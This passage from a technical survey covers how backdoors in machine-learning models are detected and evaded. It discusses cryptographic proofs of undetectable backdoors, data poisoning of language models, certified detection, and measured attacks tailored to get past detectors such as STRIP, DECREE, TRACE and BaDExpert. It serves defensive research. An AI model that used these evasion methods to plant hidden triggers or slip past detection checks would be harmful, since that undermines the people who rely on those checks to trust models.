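Whether exploitable shortcuts count as positives, along with planted backdoors, can change a detector's measured error rate a lot. Suppose ten of 100 models without planted backdoors have an exploitable shortcut, and a detector flags eight of those ten and one of the other 90. Its false positive rate is 9% if only planted backdoors count as positives, and 1.1% if exploitable shortcuts count too.

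However, a false alarm that a natural trojan could explain may still be a plain error. The TrojAI testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged. In nine of the 12 rounds they examined, these made up 4% to 14% of clean models. The testers treated them as candidates for natural trojans, but chance could account for some. If a round had only two teams, and each team's detector wrongly flagged a random 5% of clean models, nearly 10% of clean models would meet the testers' criterion.

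The detectors may also have performed poorly on models trained on certain data. In Round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. In several rounds, the candidates tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models. These patterns could reflect real shortcuts in the models or weaknesses in the detectors.

Ex-Ray, a tool from the Purdue-led team, is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. After another detector finds a pattern that changes the model's prediction from one class to another, Ex-Ray checks which internal features the pattern changes. If they are mostly the features that normally distinguish the two classes, it classifies the trigger as natural. The team reports that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, Ex-Ray might dismiss a planted trigger that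 imitates a normal difference between classes.

Trigger inversion produces a pattern, so a buyer who cares about exploitable shortcuts can test it directly by adding it to new images and counting how often the label changes. A detector based on weight statistics or noise usually gives only a score, so the buyer still has to find out what caused the alarm.

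## Whether an adversary can remove the signature

Most tests so far used backdoors that were not designed with the detector in mind. An adaptive adversary knows the detector and tries to remove the signature, which is the difference in sensitivity that the detector relies on. The adversary may be able to remove it everywhere, only where the defender looks, or only by making the backdoor less reliable.

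### A slope the attacker can't remove

Suppose adding a trigger moves an input a distance d and raises the model's score for the attacker's class by g. The score's average slope along the straight line from the clean input to the triggered one is g/d, so by the mean value theorem, the gradient's norm must be at least g/d somewhere on that line. In the ramp example, the trigger raises x₂ by 0.5 and f by 4, so the average slope is 4/0.5 = 8.

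This holds for any continuous model, so an attacker can't remove the input sensitivity everywhere, but can choose where to put it. The ramp has a slope of 40 along a fifth of the line and 0 along the rest. A defender who computed the gradient at random points on the line would find the ramp one time in five. If the attacker narrowed the ramp to a width of 0.001, its slope would be 4,000, but the defender would find it only one time in 500.

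A defender who knew the line could compare the outputs at its two ends instead of using gradients. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to search in every direction, which for a CIFAR-10 image means 3,072 dimensions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel value typically moves the image by about 5.5 in total but only about 0.1 in the trigger's direction, so nearly all of the change is unrelated to the backdoor.

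A large trigger may also require only an ordinary slope. Suppose the score must rise by 10. A faint pattern that changes all 3,072 values by 0.02 has a length of 1.1, so the average slope is 9. A 3 × 3 patch that changes its 27 values by 1 has a length of 5.2, so the average slope is only 1.9. If a clean model's score rises by 10 between two photographs 15 apart, and most of the rise occurs within a tenth of the line between them, the slope there is about 6. A visible patch can therefore be harder to distinguish from ordinary class boundaries than a faint pattern.

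The argument doesn't guarantee the steadiness that STRIP and similar tests rely on, because an attacker can put the steep part right next to the triggered inputs. But then a little camera noise or image compression may stop the backdoor from working.

### Weight sensitivity has no such limit

The slope argument works because a trigger is a change to the input. It doesn't apply to changes in the weights, since many different sets of weights compute the same function. Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated a weight comparison by reordering and rescaling hidden units, which left the model's behavior unchanged.

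Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for any network, there is another of similar size that gives exactly the same outputs but whose loss has zero gradient with respect to the weights, whichever loss is used. They wanted to show that a buyer can't rely on a few more steps of training to disrupt a backdoor. The theorem also means that a detector based on weight gradients, such as SCOD, would measure zero at every input, clean or triggered.

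An attacker can remove this signature everywhere, to first order, without weakening the attack. This would be easy to notice, because ordinary networks don't have zero weight gradients at every input. Functional attribution might also still work, since it changes many weights at once by finite amounts.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly and change the decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

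"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester limited to querying the model can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions). Finding a trigger is as hard as forging a digital signature. Noise titration only needs queries, so it could not detect such a backdoor.

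Another theorem covers the case where the bank can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to two types of network with a single hidden layer, whose random first-layer weights stay fixed during training. It assumes that certain problems are hard to solve: lattice problems for one type of network, and problems involving sparse patterns in noisy data for the other. Under these assumptions, an efficient test for the backdoor would do no better than guessing, even if it used any Jacobians and Hessians it could compute.

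This is consistent with the slope argument. The backdoored network must be steep somewhere, but honest networks can be just as steep. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find even more powerful input changes than the hidden one. The same search must succeed on honest networks, or it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. A steep direction in such a network is therefore not evidence of tampering.

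Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot detect their backdoor, which gives the trainer a large change that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. The hidden direction is therefore unusually flat instead of steep. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have such directions, but only the trainer of a backdoored network knows where to find one.

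The first layer of such a network must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs must also be whole numbers within a limited range, like pixel values. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, the best possible test does better than guessing by on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1.

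These theorems rule out a test that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. Ordinary training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive it. Other researchers have extended the white-box results to more networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues say these versions are still far from practical.

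### Attackers who can only poison the data

The cryptographic backdoors also require more control than many attackers have. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable traces, and cite the spectral signatures method as evidence. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attackers whose rule affects the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

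A training procedure that plants a rule using labeled examples also learns the rule from them. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. So an attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from labeled examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule on new lists with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. In another version, the trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights. The attacker's models largely memorized their training examples, but on new lists the accuracy of both sides was 0.48 to 0.51, no better than guessing.

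This result is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't guarantee that a sensitivity test will detect a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender already has labeled triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. In one experiment, Kaneko let the defender find likely triggers by trigger inversion and label them by observing the backdoored model. When the rule required one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule from 10,000 examples.

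### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model is backdoored may still be able to recognize a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function.
2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, and differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
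4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the complete function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could choose an original function that already contained the backdoor, then remove it. The original and modified functions would look the same to the defender, who could only guess which one they had been given.

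With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible way. To do this, the defender relearns the function from its answers on a random sample of inputs, predicts the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times. The defender flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

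Suppose V is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender can use samples of 200,000 inputs, which have at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. Each prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time if the sample contains no changed inputs, and the proof limits the defender's overall error to about 1.5%. For a large neural network, however, V can be millions or more. The guarantee would then cover only extremely rare triggers and require enormous samples.

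Christiano and colleagues also prove that the defender can sample random functions close to the suspect one instead of learning it again, with nearly the same guarantee. This resembles functional attribution, but the theorem defines closeness by how many answers differ, not by distance between weights.

When the defender has limited time, an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker can change the answer on a single input, and an efficient defender who has the complete circuit and that input can do hardly better than guessing.

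Triggered inputs are easy to detect in a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions on the input's branch. A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs needs a long branch. A branch with 30 questions covers about one input in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending up on a branch that long.

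The trigger's small region is a kind of local signature that the attacker can't remove. Neural networks are between trees and arbitrary circuits. They can represent the circuits for which defense fails, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a circuit.

### Certified detection

A defender can also limit sensitivity directly by averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralizes any backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the noise, without detecting it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the share of copies that get a particular label can rise from 5% to 95% only if the input moves by at least 3.3σ. However, more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger.

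*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses the same mathematics to detect backdoored models. If most noisy copies of a triggered image get the target label, and the trigger is short, then many noisy copies of the clean image must get it too. The detector takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each, and records the share of copies assigned to each class. It averages these shares over the images and uses the largest average as the model's score.

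With four classes, a clean model that never changes its answers scores 0.25. If a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to the target class, the score is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55. To set the threshold, the defender trains up to 100 "shadow" models on a small clean dataset and computes their scores. CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than nearly all of them.

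Detection is certain if

trigger length < σ × (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

where s is the threshold and π is the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that keep the target label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.64. With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, CBD is certain to catch triggers up to 1.90 long if 95% of the copies keep the label. If only 60% do, the limit falls to 0.51.

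The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker trained the model, so it covers adaptive attacks that meet its condition. Xiang and colleagues tested it on 50 random triggers of length 0.75 or less for each of four datasets. The guarantee covered 98% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, 98% on German traffic signs, 84% on photographs of house numbers, and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. On the same datasets, in that order, CBD detected 98%, 100%, 100% and 72% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 6%, 0%, 0% and 10% of clean models.

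The guarantee covers fewer attacks with common triggers, many of which are larger. The percentages in parentheses in the table are the shares of attacks that CBD was guaranteed to detect, based on 20 backdoored models for each trigger and dataset.

| | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
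| Square patch (BadNets) | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 25% |

For these results, Xiang and colleagues ignored the highest-scoring 20% of shadow models as outliers. With many shadow models, the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate is then 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%. Ignoring none lowers the limit to 5% but also lowers the detection rates. Both limits are guaranteed only if the shadow models tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean models.

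A buyer can't use the certificate to rule out a backdoor in a particular model, because checking the condition requires the trigger. The guarantee also excludes backdoors with several triggers or target classes, which is one reason it doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues can switch an input between two classes in either direction, so no single target class dominates.

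CBD could neither detect nor certify the warping attack WaNet. But when Xiang and colleagues took a majority vote over noisy copies of each input, WaNet's success rate fell quickly while clean accuracy hardly changed. Using both methods would leave an attacker few options with small triggers, because CBD catches the triggers that survive noise and the majority vote disables those that don't. Large triggers remain a problem for both methods.

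### When evasion costs nothing

An attacker who knows the detector may be able to evade it with an existing attack. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, tested STRIP and SCALE-UP on 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10. STRIP had an AUROC of 0.501 against an attack whose trigger varies from image to image and that succeeded 99.8% of the time. SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.599 against an attack that replaces a small part of the network and that succeeded 99.9% of the time.

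These attacks removed most or all of the signature with almost no loss of reliability. Evading STRIP or SCALE-UP therefore doesn't necessarily weaken an attack, though the triggers might still be less robust to noise or compression.

### When evasion makes the attack less reliable

Some developers have attacked their own detectors and found that evasion did have drawbacks for the attacker. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces DECREE, a detector for encoders, which turn images into vectors for other models to use. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes different images produce nearly the same vector. Backdoored encoders usually need only a small pattern, so DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern is less than 0.1 of the largest possible size. It classified about 98% to 99% of encoders correctly.

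An encoder that Feng and colleagues designed to evade DECREE scored 0.14 and passed, but its attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They conclude that DECREE is robust, because an attacker can't easily evade it and keep a high success rate. But an attacker would still do better with the adapted encoder against a buyer who runs DECREE. The buyer would reject the ordinary backdoored encoder and accept the adapted one, whose attack works about 70% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed in 97% of cases.

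In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test. Their detector, TRACE, is for models that locate and label several objects in an image. TRACE changes the image's background and adds small objects, then checks whether the model's confidence is unusually steady or unusually erratic. They trained backdoored models to evade TRACE at four strengths.

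Each cell of the table gives TRACE's AUROC, the attack success rate, and the estimated share of triggered images for which the attack succeeds and TRACE does not detect it. The estimate assumes a 5% false positive rate, normally distributed scores with equal spread, and no relation between whether an attack succeeds and whether TRACE detects it.

| Strength of evasion | A false object appears | An object disappears | An object gets the wrong label |
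|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.942 / 98% / 27% | 0.851 / 89% / 51% | 0.929 / 95% / 32% |
| Weak | 0.879 / 94% / 47% | 0.794 / 84% / 58% | 0.886 / 93% / 44% |
| Strong | 0.747 / 84% / 64% | 0.576 / 75% / 69% | 0.702 / 81% / 66% |
| Strongest | 0.620 / 73% / 65% | 0.594 / 58% / 53% | 0.614 / 68% / 61% |

Evasion lowers the attacks' success rates, and TRACE concludes that it significantly reduces attack performance. However, the estimated share of attacks that get through rises from 27% to 65% for false objects and from 32% to 66% for wrong labels. For disappearing objects, the strongest setting was worse for the attacker than the one before it on every measure, so judging from that setting alone would overstate how much evasion weakens the attack.

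BaDExpert, Xie and colleagues' detector, held up better. It fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model in small steps on a few deliberately mislabeled clean images. The copy loses the normal task but usually keeps the backdoor, so an input is suspicious if the copy's prediction still matches the original model's. BaDExpert combines this copy with a second one, fine-tuned on correct labels, which tends to lose some of the backdoor. Its average AUROC over the 12 ordinary attacks was 0.990.

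Xie and colleagues then ran seven harder tests:

| Test | AUROC | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 0.975 | 99.3% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.996 | 85.4% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.992 | 99.4% |
| A different target for each class | 0.955 | 89.1% |
| Natural trojan in a clean model | 0.923 | 99.2% |
| Fainter trigger at run time | 0.984 | 51.6% |
| Attack tailored to BaDExpert | 0.870 | 73.5% |

The first three are existing attacks that make the backdoor depend on the model's normal processing. Only the last was designed specifically against BaDExpert, and it was the most effective. Under the same assumptions as for TRACE, about 38% of its triggered inputs would get past BaDExpert and produce the attacker's intended output. The average success rate for the 12 ordinary attacks with BaDExpert in place was 5.1%. BaDExpert still blocks much of the tailored attack, but much less effectively than its other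 results suggest.

### Should developers test their own detectors?

In these three studies, the researchers who built each detector also attacked it, so they had little reason to spend months looking for the most effective attack. Feng and colleagues report their adaptive result for one encoder and one target image, and Xie and colleagues designed one tailored attack. A determined attacker might find an easier way to evade either detector.

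This objection applies most strongly to the reports of how much attackers lose by evading detection. One attempt at evasion reduced attack success from 99.9% to 69.9%, but a better attempt might reduce it less. The objection hardly weakens the finding that evasion is possible. Developers have no motive to exaggerate how badly their detectors fail, so their own tests are good evidence of the minimum an attacker can achieve. Work on adversarial examples gives more reason for caution, since detectors that relied on responses to noise often failed once other researchers designed attacks against them.

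Comparisons by other teams help, though the teams often overlap. Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.663 for SCALE-UP against WaNet on CIFAR-10, close to the figure from Hou and colleagues and far below the one in the original SCALE-UP paper. Yiming Li co-wrote all three papers, so even the lower figures are not fully independent.

Testing a detector on a backdoor designed to evade a different detector also doesn't show that it would withstand an attack designed to evade it. Keenan and colleagues used functional attribution to perfectly detect a backdoor with disguised activations, but that backdoor did not disguise how losses respond to weight changes. Functional attribution could do much worse against an attacker who disguised that too.
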